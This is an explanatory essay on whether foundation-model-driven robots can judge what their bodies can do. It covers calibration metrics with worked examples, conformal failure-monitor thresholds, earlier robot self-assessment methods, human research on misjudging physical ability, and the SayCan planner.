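# Whether robots run by foundation models know what their bodies can do

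## What it means for a robot to know what its body can do

A foundation model is a large model, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Roboticists now use these models to decide what robots with arms, wheels and legs should do and how they should move. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that general-purpose models matched or beat purpose-built control programs on many robot benchmarks within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that current models are still weak at understanding the robot's own body and capabilities, and at understanding how far a task has progressed.

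The question of whether a robot can judge what it is able to do predates foundation models, and roboticists study it as self-assessment. They test whether a robot's report about a task, usually a probability of success or a refusal, agrees with what happens when the robot tries. A robot "knows" its limits in this sense if its reports agree with the results, regardless of what goes on inside it.

### Planner and policy

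*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a household request to find the red cup and bring it to the dining table. Robots usually split this work between two kinds of program.

A planner is a language or vision-language model that chooses what the robot should do and leaves the movements to another program. Given the request for the cup, it would list four steps (locate, grasp, carry, place) and start them one after another, checking the camera images in between. A policy is the program that picks the robot's next movement from what it observes. In the systems covered here, the policy is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

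Engineers typically build a VLA on top of a vision-language model so that what that model learned about objects and words carries over to movement, as Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Some VLAs keep the output format of a language model and express each movement as a few tokens, for instance one for each direction in which the hand can move or turn and one for the gripper. Others add a separate module that generates smooth, rapid motion. In practice, VLAs and planners work at different speeds. The VLA π0.5 produces 50 actions per second, while a large general model working as a planner may take from several seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision.

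Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a working system that pairs a planner with a vision-language-action model (VLA). Asked to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks that instruction into movements lasting a few seconds each. With the same weights, the VLA controls a two-armed ALOHA robot, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. It can also carry out some tasks on one body when the developers had collected data for those tasks only on another. Whether the model can reach the top shelf therefore depends on which body it is controlling.

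One model can fill the roles of both planner and policy. GPT-6 Astra has controlled robots by sending movement targets itself. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites one test in which it took 18.56 seconds per call.

### Three questions about one cup

Suppose someone asks a robot whether it can fetch the red cup from a shelf. Answering involves three separate questions. The first is feasibility, or whether this body could do the task at all, even with perfect control. The second is competence, or how often this policy, running on this body, succeeds at the task. The third is whether the current attempt is going well. An attempt is one run of the policy from the first movement to success, failure or timeout.

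A robot can often fail at a task its body is capable of, and its chance of success in a particular attempt can differ from its usual success rate. If a person steering the arm by remote control puts the cup on the table every time, the task is feasible. If the VLA succeeds in 12 attempts out of 20, its competence is roughly 60%. But if the gripper has missed the handle in the current attempt and the arm is moving towards the table empty, the chance of success is almost zero unless the robot notices and goes back. Similarly, a VLA that usually succeeds in only one attempt out of five will probably succeed in this one if it already holds the cup steadily above the table. If the cup is on a shelf beyond the arm's reach, more training won't help, and the robot will need a longer arm, a stool or a person's help.

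If a robot's body cannot do a task, the robot's competence at it is zero, but repeated failure does not prove that the body is the problem. Twenty failures in a row may mean that the body cannot do the task or only that the policy is bad at it. The owner might need a new gripper in the first case and more training data in the second, and a robot that reports only "I will probably fail" does not tell the owner which.

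Each question also needs its own evidence. Feasibility depends on facts about the body, such as its reach, its payload, how wide its gripper opens and where its cameras are. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* distinguishes general knowledge of inverse kinematics from the judgement of whether a particular robot, in its current state, can reach a given pose. Inverse kinematics is the calculation of joint angles that would put the hand in a given place. Even when that calculation is correct, the robot may be unable to reach the pose because its arm would hit an obstacle such as a shelf on the way.

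A robot's competence is measured by how often it succeeds, and that rate describes the whole system rather than the model alone. On the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, different groups have reported success rates for Astra from 22% to 85%, depending on the test rules and on the harness, the software that supplies the model with context, tools and checks. In another comparison from the same paper, an interface that offered only ready-made skills raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 11% to 63% and lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%. A model could not work out its success rate from its weights alone, since the same weights produced both of Astra's results. It would need to know, or learn from experience, what harness and body it has.

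The evidence about the present attempt is whatever the sensors have delivered so far. Zollo and Zemel define a policy's confidence at a given moment as the probability that the task will succeed, given everything observed so far and the action just chosen. Before the robot moves, this confidence reflects its competence with one particular cup on one particular shelf. After that, it can change with each new image. Reports from the robot's own software are less reliable evidence than they seem. In the cup example, a grasping program may return "success" because it carried out the motion as commanded, even though the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf.

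### Scoring a success estimate

A success estimate, also called confidence, is the probability of success that a robot, or a program watching it, reports for an attempt. One attempt can rarely show that the estimate was wrong, because a robot that reports 90% and then drops the cup may still have estimated the probability correctly. Testing these estimates requires comparing them with how often the robot succeeds over many attempts.

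Two properties matter. Calibration is agreement between success estimates and results, so that attempts rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. In symbols, with C for the estimate and Y for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), perfect calibration means

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value of c.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks attempts that will succeed above those that will fail. A score can have either property without the other.

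Suppose that a robot makes 100 attempts to fetch the cup. On 50 of them it reports a 90% chance of success, but only 35 (70%) succeed, so it overestimates its chances. On the other 50 it reports a 40% chance, but 30 (60%) succeed, so it underestimates them.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between estimate and success rate after one has grouped the attempts by estimate:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |sₖ − mₖ|

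Here N is the number of attempts, nₖ the number in group k, sₖ their success rate and mₖ their average estimate. The robot's ECE is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20. This result depends on how the attempts are grouped. If an analyst put all 100 into one group, the average estimate and the success rate would both be 65%, and the ECE would fall to 0 even though the estimates were off by 20 percentage points in each of the original groups. Small groups can make the ECE too high. Even if the true success rate were exactly 90%, chance would typically shift the observed rate in 50 attempts by about 4 percentage points, so a well-calibrated robot will seldom have an ECE of exactly 0.

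The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between estimates and outcomes:

Brier score = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A success after an estimate of 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a failure adds 0.81. After an estimate of 40%, a success adds 0.36 and a failure adds 0.16. The total is 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.16 = 26.5, and dividing by the 100 attempts gives a score of 0.265.

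The square has a useful consequence. If an attempt truly succeeds with probability p and the robot reports c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when c equals p. A robot therefore gains nothing on average by shading its estimates up or down. The penalty for a single attempt can never exceed 1, however sure the robot was. Zollo and Zemel also use a logarithmic score, for which the penalty grows without limit as the estimate for a failed attempt approaches certainty. Someone who fears confident failures above all may prefer it.

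The AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the success ranked higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

The robot had 65 successes and 35 failures, which makes 2,275 pairs of one success and one failure. In 35 × 20 = 700 pairs, the robot estimated a 90% chance for the success and 40% for the failure. In another 35 × 15 + 30 × 20 = 1,125 pairs, the two estimates were equal, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.555. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so the robot's estimates barely distinguish its successes from its failures.

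Compare a robot that reports 65% on every attempt. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and its Brier score of 0.2275 beats the first robot's 0.265. Yet its AUROC is 0.5. It gives nobody a reason to step in on one attempt and stay out of the next. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, make the general point that a constant estimate equal to the average success rate is always perfectly calibrated, and they plot the Brier score of such a constant as a baseline for their own methods. (They also extend the Brier score to estimates that change in the course of an attempt.)

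The Brier score splits into two parts that show what is going on. One part is the squared gap between estimates and success rates. The other, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call accuracy, is s(1 − s) averaged over the groups, where s is the success rate in a group. It shrinks as the estimates sort attempts into near-certain successes and near-certain failures. For the robot that reports 90% and 40%, the parts are 0.04 and 0.225. For the constant estimate they are 0 and 0.2275. So the uneven estimates do contain a little information that the constant lacks, and bad calibration buries it. Replace 90% by 70% and 40% by 60%, and the penalty for calibration disappears:

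| Estimates on the 100 attempts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 40% on the other | 0.20 | 0.265 | 0.555 |
| 65% on all | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 70% on one half, 60% on the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The correction does not change the AUROC because it keeps the attempts in the same order. A modest number of labelled attempts is often enough to repair calibration, but better discrimination requires information that was not already in the score. The ECE in the last row is slightly too low because the correction uses success rates from the same attempts on which it is scored. On a hundred new attempts, the ECE would be above 0.

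### Setting a threshold from past cases

Many robots have a monitor, a program that watches an attempt and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The monitor may use a warning score that is not a probability, such as a measure of how unusual the arm's motion looks. Someone then has to choose the score that triggers the alarm. Conformal prediction uses past cases to set this threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen level, provided new cases resemble the old ones.

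Say that an engineer has 19 past attempts that fetched the cup successfully, each with its highest warning score. She will accept false alarms, meaning alarms during attempts that would have succeeded, on 10% of successful attempts. With n past cases and an error level α, the threshold is the k-th smallest past score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. She sorts the 19 scores, takes the 18th smallest and sets the monitor to raise an alarm whenever a new attempt scores higher.

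The rule works because, if nothing distinguishes the next successful attempt from the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only in 19th or 20th place, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. With fewer than nine past cases, the formula requires a score beyond the largest one on record, so no finite threshold can guarantee that this chance is at most 10%.

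The argument assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling the 20 cases would leave their joint probability unchanged. It requires nothing else of the scores, so even random numbers would produce false alarms at a rate of 10%. A monitor that used them would be worthless, though, because the guarantee covers only successful attempts. How many failures the alarm catches depends on how well the scores discriminate between failures and successes. A new kitchen or a worn gripper can break exchangeability. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or calibrated and those in which it is used.

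The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. If a quarter of the cups are glass, the monitor could raise false alarms on 40% of the successful attempts with glass and none of those with china and still meet the 10% target. The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of past attempts used to set the threshold. With continuous scores and independent attempts, about one in twelve sets of 19 attempts would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 20%. This is less likely with a larger set.

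### Self-assessment before foundation models

Research on robot self-assessment predates VLAs by years. In 2015, Hutchins and colleagues proposed that autonomous systems display their "self-confidence". Human experts assigned the values in advance for each scenario. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes how its authors' group replaced these values with calculated ones, starting from five factors that Aitken and colleagues set out in 2016. The group's method is called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it.

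FaMSeC splits a robot's confidence according to the stage of decision-making at which things could go wrong. For the robot and the red cup, the five factors would amount to these questions:

- Alignment with user intent: did the software turn the request into the right goal, the red cup and not the blue one?
- Model and data validity: does the robot's model of the kitchen and of its own arm match what the sensors record?
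- Solver quality: are the shortcuts that the planning software takes good enough for this task?
- Expected outcome assessment: given the plan, how favourable is the whole range of likely results?
- Historical performance and experience: how did earlier attempts at this task and similar ones go?

Israelsen and colleagues develop calculations for two of the five, expected outcome and solver quality, and test them on a simulated truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck's software treats this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. To assess the expected outcome, the software simulates many deliveries under its current plan and adds up the rewards from each. It then compares how far these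 totals rise above a minimum set by a person with how far they fall below it, and converts the ratio to a scale from −1 to +1. If every simulated delivery misses the minimum, the score is −1.

Solver quality measures how well the truck's planning program performs compared with a slower, trusted one. In one experiment, programs that searched six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted program on a small road network. On a larger network, where the trusted program searched 25 steps ahead, programs limited to seven or ten steps did far worse, so high confidence in them was justified only on the small network.

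The two scores belong together because a low expected outcome can mean either that the task is infeasible or that the planner is incompetent. Israelsen and colleagues show a case in which the expected outcome fell to −1 because the planning program stopped before it reached a good plan, not because of the road network. The solver score helps to distinguish the two causes.

The reports helped people in an online experiment, where 255 participants each supervised 40 deliveries and decided whether to send the truck or cancel. Successful deliveries earned money, a capture by the gang cost a lot, and a cancellation cost a little. Participants who saw both scores completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the truck.

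Other researchers built self-assessment on explicit lists of skills. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes what a robot can accomplish from how likely it is to accomplish it, which is close to the distinction between feasibility and competence. It also separates assessment before, during and after a task. In the demonstration, a small Nao humanoid answered questions about a dance. Its software stored the conditions each action required and the action's probability of success, which it updated after each performance. The dance as a whole had a probability of 90%. For a new sequence, the software multiplied the probabilities of the steps. Four steps at 90% each, such as locating, grasping, carrying and placing a cup, would come to about 66%. A basic action that the robot had never tried counted as 50%, so a sequence of seven untried actions would score below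 1% for lack of records, even if the robot's body could do all of them easily.

*Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a program that started with no records. It used images from a robot's drive through an office building, where the robot's job was to find people. Whenever the surroundings looked unlike anything stored so far, the program asked a person whether the robot was doing well. It learned that detection worked in corridors, where people stood upright in plain view, and failed in lab rooms, where desks and chairs hid them. On a second pass, it recognised both kinds of place without help. Because that pass followed the same route, the result is better evidence that the program can remember places than that it can judge new ones.

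An assessment made before a task can also go out of date. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found fewer task failures when people saw the robot's self-assessment beforehand, and participants took more control when the reported confidence was low. But the tasks were short and simple, and the paper warns that in longer ones an early report may lead people to push the robot past its limits. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) addressed this problem with a quick statistical test that runs throughout the task. The program recalculates its confidence when observations differ from what the robot's model predicted.

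FaMSeC and the skill library depend on engineers having written down the probability that an action leads to a given state, or the conditions under which a skill works. An ordinary VLA takes in images and an instruction and puts out movements. It has no separate table of consequences for simulating a hundred attempts to fetch a cup, so most of these calculations do not carry over directly, but the way of checking them does. Israelsen and colleagues stress that high self-confidence is not by itself evidence of competence. They compare the danger of overconfidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in an area to overrate themselves, and recommend using the Brier score to test a robot's predictions against its results. Zollo and Zemel applied this kind of test to VLAs in 2025, in what they describe as the first study of its kind.

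## How people misjudge what their own bodies can do

Israelsen and colleagues took their warning about overconfidence from psychology, where researchers have long compared what people expect their bodies to do with what they manage to do. People judge some physical limits accurately but overestimate or underestimate others. Four possible causes of these errors recur in the research: watching a skill without practising it, a changed body, missing feedback, and deliberate caution. Roboticists have tested counterparts of the changed body and the missing feedback, but the comparison with robots is still only an analogy for the other two causes.

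### Limits that people judge well

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for an action that a setting makes possible for a particular body. A ditch one metre wide affords jumping to most adults but to few toddlers. Roboticists have adopted the idea, which is close to feasibility. In an example from Ugur (2010), whether someone can climb a stair depends on their leg length as well as the height of the step.

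William Warren tested that example in 1984 by varying the height of steps relative to people's legs. People with different leg lengths all put the limit of what they could climb at 88% of their leg length, according to *Climbability*, a web page from the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center. (Warren calculated leg length as standing height minus sitting height.) Someone with 80 cm legs would therefore accept steps up to about 70 cm, and someone with 95 cm legs up to about 84 cm. A mechanical model of climbing predicted the same limit, so the judgements were realistic as well as consistent. The step height that people preferred by eye was also the one that took them the least energy to climb.

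*Mind the Gap* (Creem-Regehr, Gill and colleagues, 2019) reports from earlier work that seven-year-olds rely on a similar ratio of step height to leg length. In older adults, the highest step they can climb depends on how much strength they have lost as well as on leg length.

The limits of what a person can do are less definite than a single figure implies. Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out that researchers use very different definitions of the point at which an action becomes impossible, which makes their studies hard to compare. In some experiments, a gap counts as crossable if a person clears it at least once in three tries. Someone who succeeds on a third of her attempts has a chance of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of passing that test. If she declines to jump, the researchers will probably record that she underestimated herself, even though she may have judged her chances correctly.

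### Watching without doing

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people to find out how watching a skill affects people's confidence that they can perform it. In the first, 1,003 people online rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes on the first try, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.12 among those who had watched a five-second video of the trick once and 3.91 among those who had watched it 20 times. Spending the same extra time reading instructions or looking at a blank loading screen made no significant difference.

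Three further experiments compared how well people expected to perform with how well people did perform. Some participants watched a short video of an expert performance once and others watched it 20 times. In the darts experiment, one group predicted its scores and another group threw. In the other two, the same people predicted and then performed.

| Task | Expected after 1 viewing | Expected after 20 | Achieved after 1 viewing | Achieved after 20 |
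|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (0 to 100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Watching repeatedly raised people's expectations in all three tasks but didn't significantly change their performance. People who had watched the moonwalk only once predicted their ratings fairly accurately. These experiments tested first attempts a few minutes after a single clip, so they don't show whether watching helps people who go on to practise.

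Kardas and O'Brien used their last two experiments to look for the cause. When they cropped the tablecloth video so that viewers saw the dishes but not the performer's movements, 20 viewings no longer made people feel significantly more skilled than one. So seeing the trick succeed many times raised viewers' confidence only if they could also follow the steps.

In the final experiment, 145 museum visitors watched a man juggle bowling pins 20 times. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling, which lowered their rating of how much they had learned from 3.06 to 2.23 out of 7 and their rating of how well they could juggle from 1.85 to 1.40. Other visitors wrote an explanation of the technique or read the pins' exact weight and dimensions, and their ratings barely changed. Nobody had to juggle, so the experiment did not test whether the lower ratings were accurate.

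These viewers resemble a planner more than a VLA. Developers train most VLAs on recorded demonstrations, which usually include the robot's movements as well as images, and this training improves the policy, whereas the viewers gained confidence but no skill. A planner may have learned a great deal from text and pictures about how people pour and fold without ever receiving data from the arm it directs. To test the comparison, someone would have to vary how much of this material a model learns from and check its success estimates against attempts on a real arm. The visitors who read about the pins also give reason to doubt data sheets, since an engineer would use the same kind of information, weights and dimensions, to describe a robot to a planner.

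### Children and feedback

Many studies have found that young children overestimate what they can do. *Young children's overestimation of performance* (Xia, Poorthuis and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work in which preschoolers predicted jumps about 1.4 times as long as those they achieved, and scores in a throwing task about 1.6 times as high. In their own study, Xia and colleagues asked 101 Chinese and 98 Dutch children aged 4 and 5 to throw a one-kilogram ball. Before each throw, the children planted a flag where they expected the ball to land. An experimenter then marked where it landed and left the marker in place for the next prediction. Children in both countries overestimated their throws to the same extent, and they generally kept doing so after seeing the results.

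In earlier studies, even 4-year-olds could usually recall their last result but still predicted too much, so an inability to keep track of how they did probably doesn't explain why young children overestimate themselves. Another possible explanation is that they confuse what they expect with what they want. Xia and colleagues tested this by showing each child a video of an unfamiliar child throwing, with landing points matched to the viewer's own throws. The children overestimated the other child about as much as themselves, and sometimes more, which is hard to explain by wishes about their own performance.

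Slightly older children fit this pattern less closely. In *Gap-crossing behavior in a standardized and a nonstandardized jumping stone configuration*, Sporrel, Caljouw and Withagen (2017) tested 24 children aged 5 to 10 who had just been playing on stepping stones. On average, the children estimated that they could step 102.9 cm and managed 103.3 cm. They underestimated their jumps, predicting 114.0 cm and managing 123.8 cm.

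The average estimate for stepping was nearly perfect because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Eleven children overestimated their longest step, ten underestimated it and three got it exactly right, with errors of up to 15 cm. The overestimators could step only 93 cm on average, compared with 113 cm for the underestimators. Chance variation in the measurements may explain part of this difference, but the children may also have based their guesses partly on what is normal for their age. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes a similar pattern across tasks, in which people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Whether a study finds overconfidence may therefore depend on how hard its tasks are. Similarly, a robot that reports a 60% chance of success for every task will look overconfident on a difficult set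 of tasks and underconfident on an easy one.

Creem-Regehr and colleagues found that children overestimated their stepping ability less than adults did. Participants wearing virtual-reality headsets judged whether they could step across gaps of various widths. Children aged 9 to 12 said they could cross gaps up to 1.09 times their longest real step, and adults up to 1.29 times. But each of these groups had only 12 people, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared the gaps with eye height instead of step length. It also disappeared when they repeated the test with real gaps and new participants. The headset hid the participants' own bodies, which may have affected the two age groups differently.

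Age explains some of the conflict. In a study of doorways that Creem-Regehr and colleagues cite, children aged 4 to 7 thought they could fit through openings that were too narrow, while those aged 8 to 11 did not. Individuals also differ. Bretz, Kress and Herrmann (2026), in *The interplay of actual and perceived motor competencies, physical activity and well-being*, sorted 427 Swiss schoolchildren with an average age of almost 8 into three profiles, and only one combined poor motor skills with a high opinion of them. They also cite a long-term study in which children who overestimated their skills became more active and improved, while those who underestimated them improved little or not at all. Overestimating their skills may therefore lead children to practise more, which brings their actual ability closer to what they believed it was.

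### A body that has changed

Two experiments in *In the Elderly, Failure to Update Internal Models Leads to Over-Optimistic Predictions* (Lafargue, Noël and Luyat, 2013) suggest that older adults judge their physical abilities as if they were still young. In the first, 20 young adults and 20 people aged 66 to 84 judged the steepest slope on which they could stand upright for five seconds. Both groups put it at just under 35°. The young adults could actually stand on slopes of up to 32.9° on average, but the older group managed only 26.9°.

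In the second experiment, new participants had to act on their judgements. Each chose the highest bar they thought they could step over and walked towards it, and the experimenter stopped them at the last moment by pretending that the equipment had failed. Older adults chose bars on average 10 cm too high for them, whereas young adults chose bars 2.4 cm below their limit. Lafargue and colleagues suggest that the brain uses an internal model of the body to predict the results of a movement, and that in old age it fails to update this model as strength and balance decline. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it directly because they didn't follow anyone over time.

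Other results conflict with theirs. In *Crossing the Gap* (2020), older adults underestimated how far they could step, estimating 93.3 cm when their real limit was 98.0 cm. Young adults underestimated by more, estimating 111.4 cm when their real limit was 128.0 cm. The two studies disagree about whether older people overestimate themselves, but in both, older people's estimates were about 12 cm higher relative to their real limits than young people's were. Averages also leave out individual differences. Kawasaki and Tozawa (2020), in *Motor Function Relating to the Accuracy of Self-Overestimation Error*, tested how far 105 older adults could get in two steps and divided them into overestimators and underestimators.

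Overestimating and underestimating one's abilities can both contribute to falls. *Do Older Adults Select Appropriate Motor Strategies in a Stepping-Down Paradigm?* (2018) cites an experiment with narrow planks in which almost a third of older adults took risks. According to *Consistency and test–retest reliability of stepping tests* (2019), the danger from underestimation can develop more slowly, because people who think they are frail may move less and become weaker as a result.

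Laboratory experiments can imitate a changed body within minutes by altering what people see of their own movements. In *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation*, Evans and Landy (2025) had 16 students reach for a target without seeing their hand. The students then set an arc around the target, making it narrower the more confident they were that they had hit it. Narrower arcs earned more points, but only if the feedback on their reach fell inside. Partway through, the researchers rotated this feedback by 20°. The students soon corrected their aim, but their confidence took longer to recover, so for a while they underestimated their accuracy.

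A gradual change had a different effect. In *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* (Evans, Taylor and Landy, 2025), 20 students saw a cursor that drifted up to 10° to either side of the target, however they moved their hand. They knew the cursor was misleading and tried to ignore it, yet everyone's reaches drifted in the opposite direction. Confidence varied with the drift in their reaches for only half of them. Sudden changes may therefore make people too cautious, while slow changes, such as ageing, may pass unnoticed.

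A worn joint or a new gripper also changes what a robot can do, and roboticists have built and tested robots that update a model of their own body.

### Judging a movement without seeing the result

People can sometimes tell how a movement went before they see where it led. Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws*, had 19 experienced players take 500 free throws each. On every second throw, goggles went dark as the ball left the hand and headphones played noise, and the player had to call "hit" or "miss". A player who hits 80% of the time could be right 80% of the time by always saying "hit", so the researchers worked out how often each player would be right by chance:

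chance = H·h + (1 − H)(1 − h),

where H is the share of throws that went in and h the share that the player called as hits. They then expressed each player's accuracy as a fraction of the possible improvement on chance:

accuracy = (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance).

The player who always says "hit" is right on the 80% of throws that go in, but chance is also 80%, so the accuracy score is 0. A second player who also hits 80%, calls 80% of the throws as hits and is right 76% of the time has a chance level of 68%. Her accuracy is her 8-point gain over chance divided by the 32 points possible, or 25%, although she is right less often than the first player. The real players did better than chance on average but were biased towards "hit", which they also said faster and louder than "miss". *Can Stephen Curry really know?* (Maurer, Maurer and colleagues, 2022) also found predictions above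 chance, in 30 people who each practised 1,000 throws in a virtual game.

Greater skill doesn't remove the bias. *Influence of skill level on predicting the success of one's own basketball* (Maglott, Chiasson and Shull, 2019) found that college players were better than recreational players at recognising their successful shots but worse at recognising their misses, where they scored below chance. A strong tendency to say "in" would be enough to cause this. Someone who says "in" after 80% of shots, regardless of the outcome, will be right about 80% of the successes and only 20% of the misses.

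Some bias towards success is reasonable when bodily sensation is unreliable. Fassold, Locke and Landy (2023), in *Feeling lucky?*, distinguish evidence that people have before a movement, such as their past performance, from sensations during the movement itself. Evans and colleagues combine the two in a formula for the best estimate of where an unseen reach went:

estimated error = s · r_p / (r_p + r_m).

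Here s is how far off target the reach felt, r_p is the reliability of that feeling, and r_m is the reliability of the person's aim. Each reliability is 1 divided by the variance. If someone's reaches typically scatter by 4° and their sense of a reach's direction is typically off by 8°, the fraction is (1/64) / (1/64 + 1/16), or one fifth. A reach that felt 10° off was then probably only about 2° off. People with a poor sense of where their hand is should therefore rely mostly on how accurate their past reaches were, and will tend not to notice when a reach is unusually far off.

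Visible feedback helps only if people attribute it to the right cause. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had people hit cartoon moles on a touchscreen. During some stretches, feedback depended on how close each hit was to the mole's centre, and during others it was random. Players had to say which applied. They tended to credit skill after good feedback and chance after bad. A model fitted to 51 players' choices indicated that they thought the scoring zone was larger than it was, and so thought more of their hits deserved success.

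Like people, robots can lack feedback on their attempts, as when the grasping program returns "success" without checking for the cup. Researchers have tested programs that check the result of an attempt, and policies that learn from their own attempts.

### Caution and safety margins

The young adults who chose a bar below their limit may not have misjudged their bodies. Lafargue and colleagues cite a suggestion that underestimating one's reach improves safety by reducing the risk of losing one's balance. On this view, the older adults in their experiment had lost a useful safety margin. Creem-Regehr and colleagues found that caution also depends on the setting. When they raised the virtual gap from ground level to 15 metres, the widest gap that people thought they could cross fell from 1.26 to 1.15 times their longest real step. The height did not change how far people could step, so either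 fear had changed their estimate or they were demanding a higher chance of success, and a yes-or-no question cannot show which.

Mamassian (2008), in *Overconfidence in an Objective Anticipatory Motor Task*, used a task in which the best safety margin can be calculated. People pressed a key in time with a predictable event and earned a reward if they were on time. Some conditions penalized pressing too early, and others penalized pressing too late. When early presses are penalized, people should aim slightly late, by an amount that depends on how much their timing varies.

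Suppose a press within 50 milliseconds of the event earns a point, an earlier one loses a point and a later one counts for nothing. If a person's timing errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best delay m is the one at which the chance of losing a reward by being slightly later equals the benefit of avoiding early presses. This gives

m = σ² · ln 2 / 100, with m and σ in milliseconds.

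With a σ of 60, the best delay is 25 milliseconds. The delay depends on the square of σ, so someone who believes their σ is 30 will aim only 6 milliseconds late, about a quarter of the best delay. Mamassian's participants made this kind of mistake, underestimating both their variability (σ) and the consequences of their errors. In a longer summary, *Overconfident perceptuo-motor decisions*, Mamassian adds that they remained overconfident after practice had stopped improving their accuracy.

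Robots can have safety margins too, but engineers usually set them explicitly, for example by choosing the score at which a monitor raises an alarm. This differs from people's habit of underestimating how far they can jump, and it is an open question whether a foundation model learns a similar habit from its training data. Engineers have good reason to keep the margin out of the robot's estimate of its chance of success, because a glass cup needs more caution than a plastic one. If the robot reports its real chance of 80% for both cups, its owner can let it carry the plastic one and require 95% for the glass.

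## Telling a model what its body can reach, lift and sense

Whether a robot can fetch a cup depends on facts about its body that a camera image usually leaves out. Suppose the cup is on a shelf, 70 cm from the base of the arm. An arm that reaches 85 cm can fetch it and one that reaches 50 cm can't, yet a camera in the same place gives both robots the same picture. Distance is also hard to judge from a single image, because a cup twice as large and twice as far away looks the same.

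Seeing part of the robot does not reliably help a model identify its body. In *Robobench* (2025), a test of models as robot planners, the best score on questions about the robot's own view was 53.62, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.28 on questions about what objects are for. Models often mistook the type of robot or the camera's viewpoint. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a humanoid's joint angles and asked which of two visible bodies matched them. With two identical robots in view, GPT-5.5 was right 62% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small network trained on the robot's own movements was right more than 99% of the time.

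Engineers can supply the missing facts as a learned estimate of each skill's chance of success, a map of the space the robot can reach, a written description of the robot, or a model that the robot builds from its own movements.

### SayCan: a chance of success for each skill

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, a planner for a one-armed mobile robot with a fixed list of short skills such as "find a sponge". The language model rates how likely each skill is to be the right next step. A second network looks at the camera image and estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. The software multiplies the two numbers,

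score = P(skill is the right next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current state),

and runs the skill with the highest score. It then repeats the process until the highest-scoring option is "done".

Suppose someone asks for the cup when no cup is in view. The language model might rate "pick up the cup" at 0.6 and "find the cup" at 0.3. If their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, multiplying gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the cup first.

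The second network learns its estimates by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the network learns to predict the average reward, which equals the probability of success. This holds only if training gives late rewards full weight. If each step reduced the reward by 5%, a certain success 20 steps away would be valued at 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

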